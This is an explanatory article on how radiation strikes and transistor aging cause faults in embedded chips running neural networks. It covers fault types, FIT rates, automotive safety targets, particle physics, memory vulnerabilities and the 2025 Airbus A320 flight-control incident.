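# Radiation-induced and aging-related hardware faults in embedded processors running neural networks

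## Chips, neural networks and the kinds of fault

An embedded processor is a computer chip inside another machine, such as a camera, car, drone or satellite. Many of these chips now run neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as an image, into a prediction. The network does this by combining the input with its weights, which are large tables of numbers set during training. One run of a trained network on one input is called an inference.

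Processors running neural networks sometimes compute incorrectly. Radiation flips stored bits or damages transistors, and years of use slow circuits down. Most of these faults have no effect, but some stop the processor, and others change the network's prediction without any visible sign of an error.

### The chips

The smallest device in this field is the microcontroller, which holds a processor, its memory and its input and output circuits on one chip. A microcontroller typically runs at 40 to 400 MHz, has a few hundred kilobytes of memory and draws milliwatts of power (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025, *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*). GAP8, an ultra-low-power chip from the company GreenWaves, is near the upper end of this class. It has one controlling core, eight worker cores, 64 kilobytes of fast memory and 512 kilobytes of slower memory (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou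 and Sentieys, 2022, *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform*).

Heavier workloads run on a system-on-chip, which combines processor cores that can run Linux with other units. One common unit is an embedded graphics processor (GPU), which has many small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia's Jetson boards are a well-known example. Another common unit is a neural accelerator, a circuit that mostly multiplies and adds.

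A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the buyer can rewire, for example to build an accelerator. Millions of bits in a configuration memory determine what its gates and wires do, so a flipped bit can change the circuit itself. For *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) built an accelerator on a chip that combines Linux-capable cores with an FPGA. The vendor's software marked 13.2 million of the 30.9 million configuration bits as essential.

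Most of these products are commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) chips, which are sold for general use and not specially designed to resist radiation or last a very long time. Buyers choose them because they are cheap, fast and use little power. Hardening a chip tends to make it more expensive, slower and less power-efficient. In *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024), Baldi, Campos and colleagues report that one standard measure, keeping three copies of every weight register so that two good copies outvote a bad one, adds 200% to the circuitry.

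Commercial parts often lack error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let hardware detect and repair a limited number of flipped bits. The board that Memon and colleagues tested has 2 GB of external working memory (DRAM) without ECC, because its single memory chip cannot provide it. But a small memory inside the main chip does have ECC, and a Linux driver reports its corrections.

### One inference, step by step

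The same board runs ResNet-20, a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The weights are already in DRAM when a Linux program places a picture there. A direct-memory-access engine, a circuit that moves data without help from the processor, then streams instructions to the accelerator in the FPGA. The accelerator follows these instructions to copy weights and picture data into its own on-chip memory and feed them to a systolic array, a grid of multiply-accumulate units that pass data to their neighbours at each clock cycle. Each unit multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum.

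The sums a layer outputs are called its activations, and they are the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the accelerator writes ten scores back to DRAM, and the program picks the class with the highest score. The whole process takes about 23 milliseconds on this 16 × 16 array.

A particle can hit instructions and control registers as well as weights. The compiled network has 568,474 constants, nearly all of them weights, which take up about 1.14 MB at 16 bits each. Its 101,840 instructions take up another 0.92 MB at nine bytes each. Control registers hold settings such as the size of a layer or the address of the next block of data, and one wrong bit there can make the accelerator read the wrong memory or wait for data that never arrives.

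How long a wrong bit affects results depends on where it is stored. On a microcontroller, the weights and the program are usually in flash, which keeps its contents without power, while activations and scratch data are in working memory. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) therefore measures the two separately. A corrupted weight affects every later inference until it is reloaded.

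Activations are short-lived. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2020) describes a widely used framework for microcontrollers that keeps all run-time data in a single fixed block of memory called the arena. *TinySeg* (2024) explains that each activation stays in the arena from its creation to its last use, after which other data may take its space. A bit flip in an activation therefore has no effect if it occurs after the last use.

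Baldi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a custom particle-detector chip that finishes an inference in a single 25-nanosecond clock cycle. No activation stays in memory longer than that, so they treat only the weights as vulnerable.

The numbers themselves come in two main formats. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127).

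Quantization stores the network's numbers in few bits instead, commonly as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127. A scale and a zero point convert them back:

value ≈ scale × (integer − zero point).

With a scale of 0.05 and a zero point of 0, the stored 8-bit integer 40 stands for 2.0, and the format can represent only values from −6.4 to 6.35. Abushahla and colleagues report that 8-bit integers need a quarter of the memory and about a twentieth of the energy per multiplication. The format also limits how much one flipped bit can change a value, whereas a flip in a floating-point exponent can multiply the value by an enormous factor.

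### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's main safety standard, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. A fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always lead to a failure. If a neutron flips a bit in a stored weight, the flipped bit is the fault, and the wrong sum that the array computes from it is an error. If the car then does not brake for a pedestrian, that is a failure.

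Faults also differ in how long their cause lasts. A transient fault leaves the circuit intact. *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on catching silent errors in processors, attributes these faults to energetic particles that release enough electric charge in the silicon to flip a logic state. The disturbance passes almost at once, but the wrong value may stay in memory for months, until something overwrites it.

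A permanent fault is physical damage or wear that remains after software rewrites the data or an operator cycles the power. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists three origins: defects that factory tests miss, hidden weaknesses that surface early in use, and aging, which slowly degrades transistors and wires. The simplest form is the stuck-at fault, where a point in the circuit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input.

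Intermittent faults fall between transient and permanent faults because their physical cause remains but its effects come and go. According to *LLM-PRISM*, some weak circuits fail only at particular voltages or clock frequencies, so a chip may pass a bench test at one setting and give wrong results at another. ISO notes that intermittent faults can also appear when a component is about to break down.

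The three kinds of fault are hard to tell apart from outside the chip. If a restart clears a malfunction, the cause may have been a particle strike or a marginal circuit that is working again for now. Memon and colleagues therefore recommend recording which recovery step worked without treating it as evidence of the fault's cause.

### What the user sees

A fault that reaches a running program can have several outcomes. It is masked if its effect disappears before reaching the output, for example because the program overwrites the bad value before reading it. It causes silent data corruption if the output is wrong but there is no crash, warning or error message.

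For neural networks, that second outcome, corruption, needs to be divided further. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, working with a network that reads handwritten digits, treat corruption as tolerable if the scores change but the predicted digit stays the same, and as critical if the digit changes.

The remaining outcome is a crash or hang, which many papers call a detected unrecoverable error. On GAP8, the team could distinguish four forms: an illegal instruction, a failure to allocate memory, an exception in the vendor's software kit, and a program that exceeded its time limit, for example because of an endless loop. A functional interrupt occurs when a particle stops a device or its operating system until someone restarts it.

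Stopped service and wrong answers require different defences. A watchdog, a timer that restarts a program when it stops responding, catches hangs but not wrong predictions that arrive on time. Finding those requires checking the content of the predictions.

Measured rates also depend on how outputs are checked. Memon and colleagues recorded only the predicted class, so they could not detect tolerable corruption, whereas the GAP8 test counted both kinds of corruption. This difference alone can lead two papers to report quite different rates of "silent data corruption".

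### From a particle beam to a failure rate

At sea level, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, far too few for a practical test of one chip. Researchers therefore put the chip in a particle beam. The beam that irradiated GAP8 delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so one second in the beam gave the chip roughly the same neutron exposure as 30 years at sea level.

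The test yields a cross section: the number of observed events divided by the fluence, which is the number of particles that have crossed each square centimetre. The result is an area. One can picture it as the size of a target on the chip, such that every particle that hits the target causes an event. Multiplying by the natural flux turns it into a rate, which engineers express in FIT (failures in time), the expected failures per billion hours of operation:

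FIT = cross section × particle flux × 10⁹ hours.

At 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, a chip with a cross section of 10⁻⁸ cm² has 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ events per hour, or 130 FIT. This is one failure in about 7.7 million hours, or roughly 880 years of continuous operation. The owner of a single device will probably never see one, but a company running a million of them around the clock should expect about three a day.

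Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues did this sum for GAP8 in 2022. Their average cross section over five programs, counting silent corruption together with crashes and hangs, was 1.34 × 10⁻⁹ cm². That corresponds to 17 FIT, or one failure every 57 hours or so across a million devices. (They printed 66.6 hours, which does not quite follow from the cross section and flux they give.)

A FIT rate from a beam test holds only for the program that ran in the beam, the kind of event the testers counted and the flux they assumed. The rate is proportional to that flux. The formula also assumes that the chip is equally likely to fail in every hour. This assumption suits particle strikes in a steady environment but not wear, which makes failure more likely as the chip ages.

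### The 10 FIT target for cars

Whether 130 FIT is acceptable depends on what the chip controls. For production road vehicles, ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets requirements for safety-related electronics. Engineers first set safety goals, for example that power steering must never turn the wheel without a command. They then assign each goal an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the least stringent, to D.

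The 10 FIT figure applies to the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes it as the average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item. An "item" here is a complete vehicle function, including its sensors, processors and motors. The table takes its values from Texas Instruments (2020) and the PMHF's status from In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016).

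| Level of the safety goal | PMHF target | Status of the PMHF target | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 100 FIT | recommended | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | 100 FIT | required | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | 10 FIT | required | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The two percentages measure how well the design handles faults that could violate the goal on their own and faults that go unnoticed until another fault occurs.

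The 10 FIT limit thus applies to how often the hardware of a whole item violates one safety goal, not to how often a single chip malfunctions. In an example steering system from In Compliance Magazine, the motor driver has a dangerous failure mode with a rate of 28 FIT. A safety mechanism cuts the power when the measured current differs from the commanded current, which catches an estimated 90% of cases. Only 2.8 FIT then count directly toward the limit, and the other 25.2 FIT matter only if the safety mechanism has also failed.

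A data sheet for one automotive chip, the TCAN1167-Q1, shows the same gap between raw faults and violations. Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a total of 19.31 FIT, including 1.20 FIT from transient faults, and a PMHF of 3.67 FIT.

An observed error rate of 130 FIT does not automatically disqualify a camera processor from a car function rated ASIL D. Tolerable corruption causes no harm, and a processor crash may be harmless if the car detects it in time and moves to a safe state. In the worst case, where every error would violate the safety goal, safety mechanisms would have to catch more than 92% of them, and that would leave none of the 10 FIT budget for the sensor, the power supply or the brakes. Customers and suppliers can divide the budget among themselves.

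The 10 FIT target is also somewhat flexible. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a note on safety analysis, reproduces the 2018 targets under the heading "possible source" for deriving a target value. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) also allows a different method, which examines each possible cause of a violation separately. It requires protection against transient faults only where they prove relevant, for instance because of the chip technology. It does not cover nominal performance, so if a network misses a pedestrian while the hardware is working correctly, the miss does not count towards the 10 FIT. The standard is being revised, and ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on the draft on 14 October 2026.

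## How radiation flips bits and damages chips

A chip fails far more often in orbit than on the ground because many more particles pass through it there. A particle's effect depends on how much electric charge it releases in the silicon, and where.

### Particles on the ground, in the air and in orbit

*Reliability-Centric High-Level Synthesis* (2007) lists three sources of flipped bits at ground level: high-energy neutrons from cosmic rays, neutrons captured by boron-10, and alpha particles from impurities in the chip's materials.

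Cosmic rays are fast atomic nuclei, mainly protons, from outside the solar system. When one hits a nitrogen or oxygen nucleus high in the atmosphere, the collision throws out fragments that hit further nuclei, creating a shower of particles. The neutrons in this shower matter most for electronics. They have no electric charge, so they pass electrons without losing energy, and many reach the ground. For the same reason, a neutron can affect a circuit only indirectly, by hitting an atomic nucleus in or near a transistor and producing charged fragments that disturb the circuit.

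After enough collisions, a neutron moves no faster than the heat motion of the atoms around it and is called thermal. A thermal neutron cannot break up a silicon nucleus, but boron-10, which makes up about a fifth of natural boron, readily absorbs it and splits. This usually produces an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) of 1.47 million electronvolts (MeV) and a lithium nucleus of 0.84 MeV. Chipmakers add boron to silicon to control how it conducts, and older processes also used a boron-rich glass as insulation right above the transistors. Most manufacturers have dropped that glass, but some boron remains in the silicon and around metal contacts. The number of thermal neutrons varies with the surroundings, because water, concrete and fuel slow fast neutrons down.

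Alpha particles also come from traces of uranium and thorium in packaging. They travel only a few hundredths of a millimetre in silicon, so the source has to be almost touching the circuit. Intel discovered this problem in the late 1970s, when bits in its DRAM chips flipped at random but the affected cells worked normally once rewritten. In 1978 its engineers Timothy May and Murray Woods traced the flips to radioactive impurities in the ceramic packages. Manufacturers switched to purer materials, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. IBM ran experiments on such errors from 1978 to 1994 but did not disclose them until 1996.

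Cosmic-ray showers also produce muons, the most numerous charged particles at sea level. Muons ionize silicon weakly, but so little charge can now flip a memory cell that researchers have begun to include them in risk assessments, as in *Risk assessment of muon single-event effects for low-altitude aircraft* (2026).

The flux rises steeply with altitude:

| Location | Main particles | Approximate flux per cm² per hour |
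|---|---|---|
| Sea level | neutrons above 10 MeV | 13 |
| 12 km, middle latitudes | neutrons above 10 MeV | 6,000 |
| Space station orbit, behind shielding | protons, 120 MeV on average | 30,000 |

The value for 12 km is the usual design figure in avionics. The orbital value follows from *Radiation Damage Study of SensL J-Series Silicon Photomultipliers Using 101.4 MeV Protons* (2020), which calculated 2.6 × 10⁸ protons per square centimetre per year for sensors inside a small satellite. Most of these protons strike during short passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the Earth's magnetic field is weak and the inner radiation belt comes closest to the ground.

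Orbit also exposes chips to heavy ions, which the atmosphere would otherwise break up. *High-End Space Electronics*, a 2025 paper on protecting commercial chips, modelled the space station's orbit for 2022 and estimated a total flux of 1.19 particles per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle), of which heavy ions made up 0.0005. Only about one particle in 2,400 is a heavy ion, but each releases far more charge than a fast proton.

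Several experiments have counted upsets in flight. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft* (Dyer, Ryden and colleagues) cites a 1996 Saab experiment that recorded one upset every 200 flight hours in 4 megabits of SRAM, the fast memory inside most processors. At that rate, about ten upsets per gigabyte per hour, the 1.14 MB of constants in the ResNet-20 accelerator described earlier would have one bit flipped about every 90 flight hours if stored in SRAM of that generation.

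Strong solar eruptions sometimes add to this background by sending out protons energetic enough to create neutrons in the atmosphere that are detected on the ground. The 77th such event since the 1940s occurred on 11 November 2025. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's space-weather centre, reports that dose rates at about 12 km rose to nearly ten times normal, and cites an estimate of around 60 upsets per gigabyte per hour at the peak. Dividing that estimate by the rise in dose rate gives about six upsets per gigabyte per hour in normal conditions, the same order of magnitude as the Saab result.

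The largest event on record, in February 1956, increased neutron flux by a factor of about 50 at ground level and up to 2,000 at 12 km, according to *Recreating the enhanced neutron environment of GLE 77 at TRIUMF* by Hands, Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues. Dyer and colleagues expect an event of that size every 50 to 70 years and estimate that it would cause 4,176 upsets per gigabyte per hour at altitude, compared with 2.7 on the ground. At that rate, the same 1.14 MB of constants would collect nearly five flipped bits an hour in flight. These are model results, since nobody counted upsets in 1956.

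### From a particle track to a flipped bit

A charged particle that crosses silicon knocks electrons loose from atoms along its path, leaving a thin column of free electrons and "holes", the positively charged gaps where those electrons used to be. Physicists describe the density of this column by the particle's linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it loses per unit of path divided by the density of the material. LET is usually given in MeV·cm²/mg.

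An LET of 1 MeV·cm²/mg translates into charge as follows. Silicon has a density of 2,330 mg/cm³, so the particle loses 2,330 MeV per centimetre, or 0.233 MeV per micrometre. Freeing one electron takes about 3.6 electronvolts on average:

233,000 eV ÷ 3.6 eV ≈ 65,000 electrons per micrometre

65,000 × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs ≈ 10 femtocoulombs (fC) per micrometre.

Most of this charge disappears harmlessly as electrons and holes recombine. But if the track passes through or near the drain (the output terminal) of a transistor that is switched off, the electric field there pulls electrons in within picoseconds, and others diffuse in from the surrounding silicon a little later. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) identifies this drain region as the part of a memory cell most sensitive to particles.

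An SRAM cell stores a bit in two inverters connected in a loop, so that the output of each holds the other in its current state. The collected charge briefly changes the voltage on one side of the loop. A transistor on that side supplies current to restore the voltage, but in the meantime the wrong voltage starts to switch the other inverter. If that inverter switches before the voltage recovers, the loop settles in the opposite state and the cell holds the wrong bit.

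The critical charge is the minimum charge that a node must collect for this to happen. In a modern SRAM cell it is roughly 1 fC (about 6,000 electrons) or less. At 10 fC per micrometre, a tenth of a micrometre of track can therefore flip a bit if the node collects all of the charge.

This comparison explains why different particles cause upsets in different ways. A 120 MeV proton has an LET of about 0.005, so it leaves about 0.05 fC of charge per micrometre and usually passes through without effect. Like a neutron, it causes upsets mainly when it hits a nucleus. An alpha particle from packaging leaves about 6 fC per micrometre, enough to flip a cell directly. The lithium nucleus from a boron-10 capture releases about 37 fC before stopping within a few micrometres. Ionization grows with the square of a particle's charge, so an iron nucleus, with 26 times the charge of a proton, ionizes almost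 700 times as densely at the same speed.

*FinFET and Nanowire SRAM Radiation Hardness Studies using Ab initio-TCAD Simulation Framework* (2022) simulated strikes on individual memory cells at many positions and from several directions, using tracks of 12.5 fC per micrometre, an LET of about 1.2. In a cell built from FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors of most recent processors, the simulations predicted flips from neutrons of 0.44 MeV upwards. The sea-level figure of 13 neutrons per hour includes only those above 10 MeV, so it leaves out some that could flip such a cell. In the simulations, a track through the source and drain flipped the complete cell at a lower LET than the track that released the most charge in a single transistor.

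A high critical charge alone does not make a cell robust. In the 65-nanometre study, a conventional cell had a higher critical charge than one made of minimum-size transistors, but its error rate under alpha particles was 40% higher because its larger drains collected more of the charge. Critical charge also falls with supply voltage, according to the same paper, so chips that save power by running at low voltage are easier to upset.

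### Single flips, clusters, pulses and hangs

A single-event upset occurs when a single particle flips one or more stored bits, usually just one. When cells are small and close together, however, the particle's track can cross several of them, or the charge along the track can spread to neighbouring cells. *Neutron-induced strike* (2017) studied how several points in a 14-nanometre FinFET circuit collect charge from the same strike. In the Saab flight experiment, 2% of upsets involved multiple bits.

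Clusters matter because common error-correcting codes can repair only one wrong bit per word of memory. Designers therefore interleave words, so that neighbouring cells belong to different words and a cluster of flips becomes several repairable errors. Clusters are hard to count correctly in an intense beam, where two particles may strike neighbouring cells before the tester reads the memory. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) presents a test chip that checks itself so often that researchers can tell individual events apart.

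A particle can also strike logic, the circuits that compute rather than store. The strike causes a short voltage pulse, which has no lasting effect unless a storage element captures it. The pulse may fade on its way through the gates, reach a gate whose other input already determines the output, or arrive when no storage element is taking in a value. Faster clocks make the last case less likely. A 50-picosecond pulse spans 2% of a clock cycle at 400 MHz but 10% at 2 GHz. If the pulse occurs in a multiply-accumulate unit and a storage element captures it, the error enters the running sum.

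Functional interrupts arise when the flipped bit controls the device itself, for example in a state machine, a configuration register or the program counter. *Irradiation Tests for Commercial Off-the Shelf Components with Atmospheric-like Neutrons and Heavy-Ions* (2023) reports that one commercial part exposed to heavy ions with an LET of 45 suffered a firmware block, in which its built-in software stopped working, about every 7.4 seconds. This corresponds to a calculated cross section of 8 × 10⁻⁵ cm². Such ions are so rare in low Earth orbit that the expected number of blocks in a three-year mission is 0.00018. This calculation uses only the flux of strongly ionizing ions. Weaker ions and protons are far more common, so the true rate is higher if they can also block the part.

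### SRAM, DRAM, flash and configuration memory

Where a neural network's numbers are stored affects how often radiation changes them and what it takes to restore them. SRAM, which holds activations and working copies of weights inside the chip, has the small critical charge described above. Many processors protect large SRAM blocks with ECC but leave registers and small buffers unprotected.

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. This capacitor has shrunk much less than the rest of the cell, so a DRAM cell takes several times more charge to upset than an SRAM cell. As a result, modern DRAM has a low upset rate per bit. The charge leaks away over time, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell many times a second. This refresh does not repair an upset, because the chip rewrites the wrong value. A strike on the circuits that select rows and columns can corrupt thousands of bits at once.

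Flash stores data as electrons trapped in an insulated layer, which ordinary voltage disturbances cannot empty. Neutrons at ground level rarely change the stored data. A heavy ion can remove enough electrons to flip a bit, especially in flash that stores several bits per cell, where the charge levels are close together. The control circuits are more vulnerable than the stored data. They can hang like any other logic, and the circuits that generate the high voltage for writing and erasing tend to fail early as the absorbed dose grows. On a microcontroller that keeps weights in flash, the stored weights may therefore survive radiation that stops the chip from updating them.

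An FPGA's configuration memory usually consists of SRAM cells as well. A flip there may disconnect a wire or alter a logic function, and every inference then runs on the altered circuit until the device reloads its configuration. Until then, this transient fault looks like permanent damage. Many systems reload or check the configuration continuously, which engineers call scrubbing. Some FPGAs store their configuration in flash instead of SRAM, which largely removes this problem.

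### Smaller transistors and larger memories

Smaller transistors and lower voltages reduce the critical charge, so engineers long expected each new chip generation to be more vulnerable. But a smaller cell is also a smaller target and collects less charge, and the change from flat ("planar") transistors to FinFETs strengthened this offsetting effect.

In a planar transistor, current flows along the surface of the silicon, and the drain can collect charge from a large volume below. In a FinFET, current flows through a thin upright fin a few tens of nanometres tall. A particle that releases 10 fC of charge per micrometre of its track releases only about 0.4 fC in 40 nanometres of fin. Charge from the silicon underneath can enter only through the fin's narrow base.

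According to *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022), FinFET SRAM cells have the same critical charge as planar cells of the same generation but fewer upsets, because they collect less charge. In simulations cited by the survey, FinFETs reduced the error rate at ground level 15-fold. Proton tests from 2012 showed a smaller improvement, with 22-nanometre FinFET SRAM and logic storage elements having between 1.5 and 4 times fewer upsets than planar ones at 32 nanometres. Intel's engineers reported a further improvement for the 14-nanometre generation in 2015. The proton tests are a better guide to real chips than the simulations, though they compare two generations as well as two transistor designs.

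A chip's total upset rate is the rate per megabit on its data sheet multiplied by the number of megabits in use, so a low rate per megabit does not guarantee few upsets. Moving from 32 to 22 nanometres while quadrupling the memory leaves the total unchanged at best. If the rate per megabit falls only by a factor of 1.5, the smaller measured improvement, the new chip has 2.7 times as many upsets as the old one. Running neural networks is a reason to add on-chip memory, because keeping weights and activations on the chip saves time and energy.

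### Lasting damage

Radiation also changes the material of a chip, either gradually or in a single strike. Total ionizing dose is the radiation energy a chip has absorbed over time, traditionally measured in rads (1 rad equals 0.01 joules per kilogram). In the insulating oxide layers of a transistor, radiation frees electrons and holes just as it does in silicon. The electrons escape quickly, but some of the holes remain trapped and give the oxide a permanent positive charge. This charge shifts the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on, and opens leakage paths along the edges of transistors. In modern chips the gate oxide is too thin to trap much charge, so most of the damage comes from charge trapped in the thicker oxide between transistors. The chip draws increasing current, its timing shifts, and eventually some function fails.

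The proton fluence in the space station's orbit gives a rough idea of the dose:

dose in rad = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ × LET × fluence

1.6 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 × 2.6 × 10⁸ ≈ 20 rad per year.

This covers only protons that get through the satellite's structure. Thin shielding also lets in electrons and slower protons, which can raise the dose to hundreds of rad a year or more. *Proton Irradiation of SiPM arrays for POLAR-2* (2022), a study for a detector on the Chinese space station, predicts that protons will deposit most of the energy in the detector's electronics at an altitude of about 383 km. Behind a few millimetres of aluminium, the dose is commonly about a thousand rad a year in higher polar orbits and several thousand in geostationary orbit.

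As a rule of thumb, commercial parts begin to fail between 5,000 and 50,000 rad, though some fail earlier and others last much longer. The range is wide because manufacturers do not control radiation tolerance and may change a process without notice. Spacecraft teams therefore test the actual board, as several have done with Nvidia's Jetson. In the space station's orbit, a well-shielded commercial processor will probably be obsolete long before dose disables it, and single-event effects are the main concern. In geostationary orbit, the same processor might reach 5,000 rad within a year or two. On the ground and in aircraft, the dose is negligible.

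Displacement damage occurs when a proton or neutron knocks a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal, leaving a defect that traps electrons or helps them leak. Engineers express the total damage as the fluence of 1 MeV neutrons that would do equal damage. For the space station's orbit, the 2020 study of light sensors gives 4.3 × 10⁸ of these neutrons per square centimetre per year. Digital transistors generally tolerate more than 10¹² per square centimetre, so this has little effect on a processor. Light sensors are much more sensitive, so in a satellite that classifies images, the camera may degrade well before the chip that runs the network. The network would then receive noisier images even though the chip still computes correctly.

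Latch-up can destroy a chip in a moment. The layers of silicon that form neighbouring transistors also form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. This switch is normally off, but a particle can turn it on, and it then keeps itself on. A large current flows and may melt a wire or burn out a transistor. Lowering the current to zero ends the latch-up, so a protection circuit can save the chip if it cuts the power quickly enough, but a software reset does not help. Dyer and colleagues know of at least three major pieces of aircraft equipment with a latch-up problem and mention it as a possible cause of smoke in a cockpit. Related effects, burnout and gate rupture, mainly threaten the high-voltage transistors in power supplies.

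A single particle can also do lasting damage to one memory cell. In DRAM, a small cluster of displaced atoms may make a cell leak its charge before the next refresh. The cell then appears stuck at one value, or fails only when the chip is hot or the refresh interval is long. Some of these cells recover over days or weeks as atoms move back into place. If a weight occupies such a cell, reloading the network restores the weight for only a fraction of a second, unless the software moves it to another address.

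### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched nose-down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA.

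The suspected component was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. The aircraft has two, and BEA considers it likely that the event happened as control switched between them. The airline identified the second computer as faulty and replaced it, according to its service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its technical notice to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC hardware, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have this problem. The company warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command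 and overload the aircraft's structure.

Before the next flight, airlines had to either load the previous software, L103+, or replace both computers with units that already had it, which Airbus estimated at three hours of work. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The number that needed work was probably much smaller than 6,000. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, covers 2,007 American aircraft but estimates that only about 550 had a configuration that might require modification.

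The solar explanation does not fit the date. University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) calls Airbus's reference to intense solar radiation puzzling, because radiation levels on 30 October were normal for that altitude. The large solar event came twelve days later. SIDC concludes that an ordinary cosmic ray was the more plausible trigger. Dyer and colleagues, who include the two Surrey commentators, also consider a cosmic ray probable.

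The evidence that any particle was responsible is indirect. SIDC writes that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a single-event upset. Airbus did not describe those tests in its press releases or its notice to airlines. A flipped bit leaves no physical mark, so examining the computer afterwards could not show whether a particle was responsible. The NTSB's preliminary report refers to "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European regulator issued in July 2026 to replace its emergency order, does not mention radiation either and calls a malfunction of the computer a possible contributing factor.

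Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how older software could cure a hardware vulnerability. Aircraft computers normally survive upsets because other channels check their results and because software keeps several copies of critical values. On the Airbus A380's landing-gear system, Daniels and other developers stored three copies of such data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect and repair a corrupted copy. ECC memory also helps, but it does not protect the registers inside a processor. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not check and whose data lacked such copies, but calls this a guess. The NTSB investigation was still open when the article appeared in May 2026.

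The ELAC runs conventional control software, not a neural network, and the remedy was to run an earlier version of that software on the same type of computer.

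## How chips wear out, and why some wear out early

A chip can also fail without being struck by a particle. Whenever it runs, strong electric fields act across insulators a few nanometres thick, current flows through very narrow wires, and both heat up. Over time, this breaks chemical bonds and makes atoms drift. For most of a chip's life, the damage only slows its circuits, and designers leave spare time in each clock cycle to allow for that. Errors begin when the wear exceeds what the designers planned for.

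### How transistors age

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate draws enough charge into the silicon beneath. A thin insulator, the gate oxide, separates the gate from the silicon. During manufacture, hydrogen attaches to silicon atoms at the boundary with the oxide, filling bonds that would otherwise be left dangling.

Bias temperature instability damages this boundary. A p-type transistor is on when its gate voltage is negative relative to its source. Hanif and Shafique (2021) explain in *DNN-Life* that this voltage can break the silicon-hydrogen bonds. The broken bonds trap positive charge, which counteracts the negative gate voltage and so increases the magnitude of the threshold voltage, the gate voltage needed to switch the transistor on. N-type transistors, which switch on with a positive gate voltage, age in a similar way, though usually less. Absorbed radiation also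 shifts threshold voltages.

Part of this damage reverses when the transistor switches off. Some trapped charge escapes, at first within microseconds and then more and more slowly, but the rest of the damage remains. The measured shift therefore depends on how soon after the stress the measurement is taken.

Engineers often describe the shift with a formula of this kind:

ΔVth ≈ A × V^γ × e^(−Ea/kT) × D^m × t^n

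V is the gate voltage, T the absolute temperature, D the duty cycle (the fraction of time the transistor is under stress) and t the total time. Ea is the activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the process, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The other symbols are constants that engineers fit to measurements. The time exponent n is small, often about one-sixth, so most of the shift comes early. If n is one-sixth, a transistor that shifts by 50 millivolts (mV) in ten years has already shifted by 34 mV after one.

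*Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs* (Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues, 2021) also uses 50 mV as the ten-year shift in 14-nanometre FinFETs, but associates 20 mV with one to two years, which implies slower early growth. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) still uses 50 mV for about ten years of aging. The two papers share an author and both use transistor models fitted to Intel's 14-nanometre measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

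The duty cycle matters most in memory. An SRAM cell has two p-type transistors, one on each side of its loop, and the stored bit determines which of them is on. If the cell holds the same bit for years, one side ages much more than the other and the cell becomes easier to disturb. Wear is lowest when the cell holds a 1 half the time.

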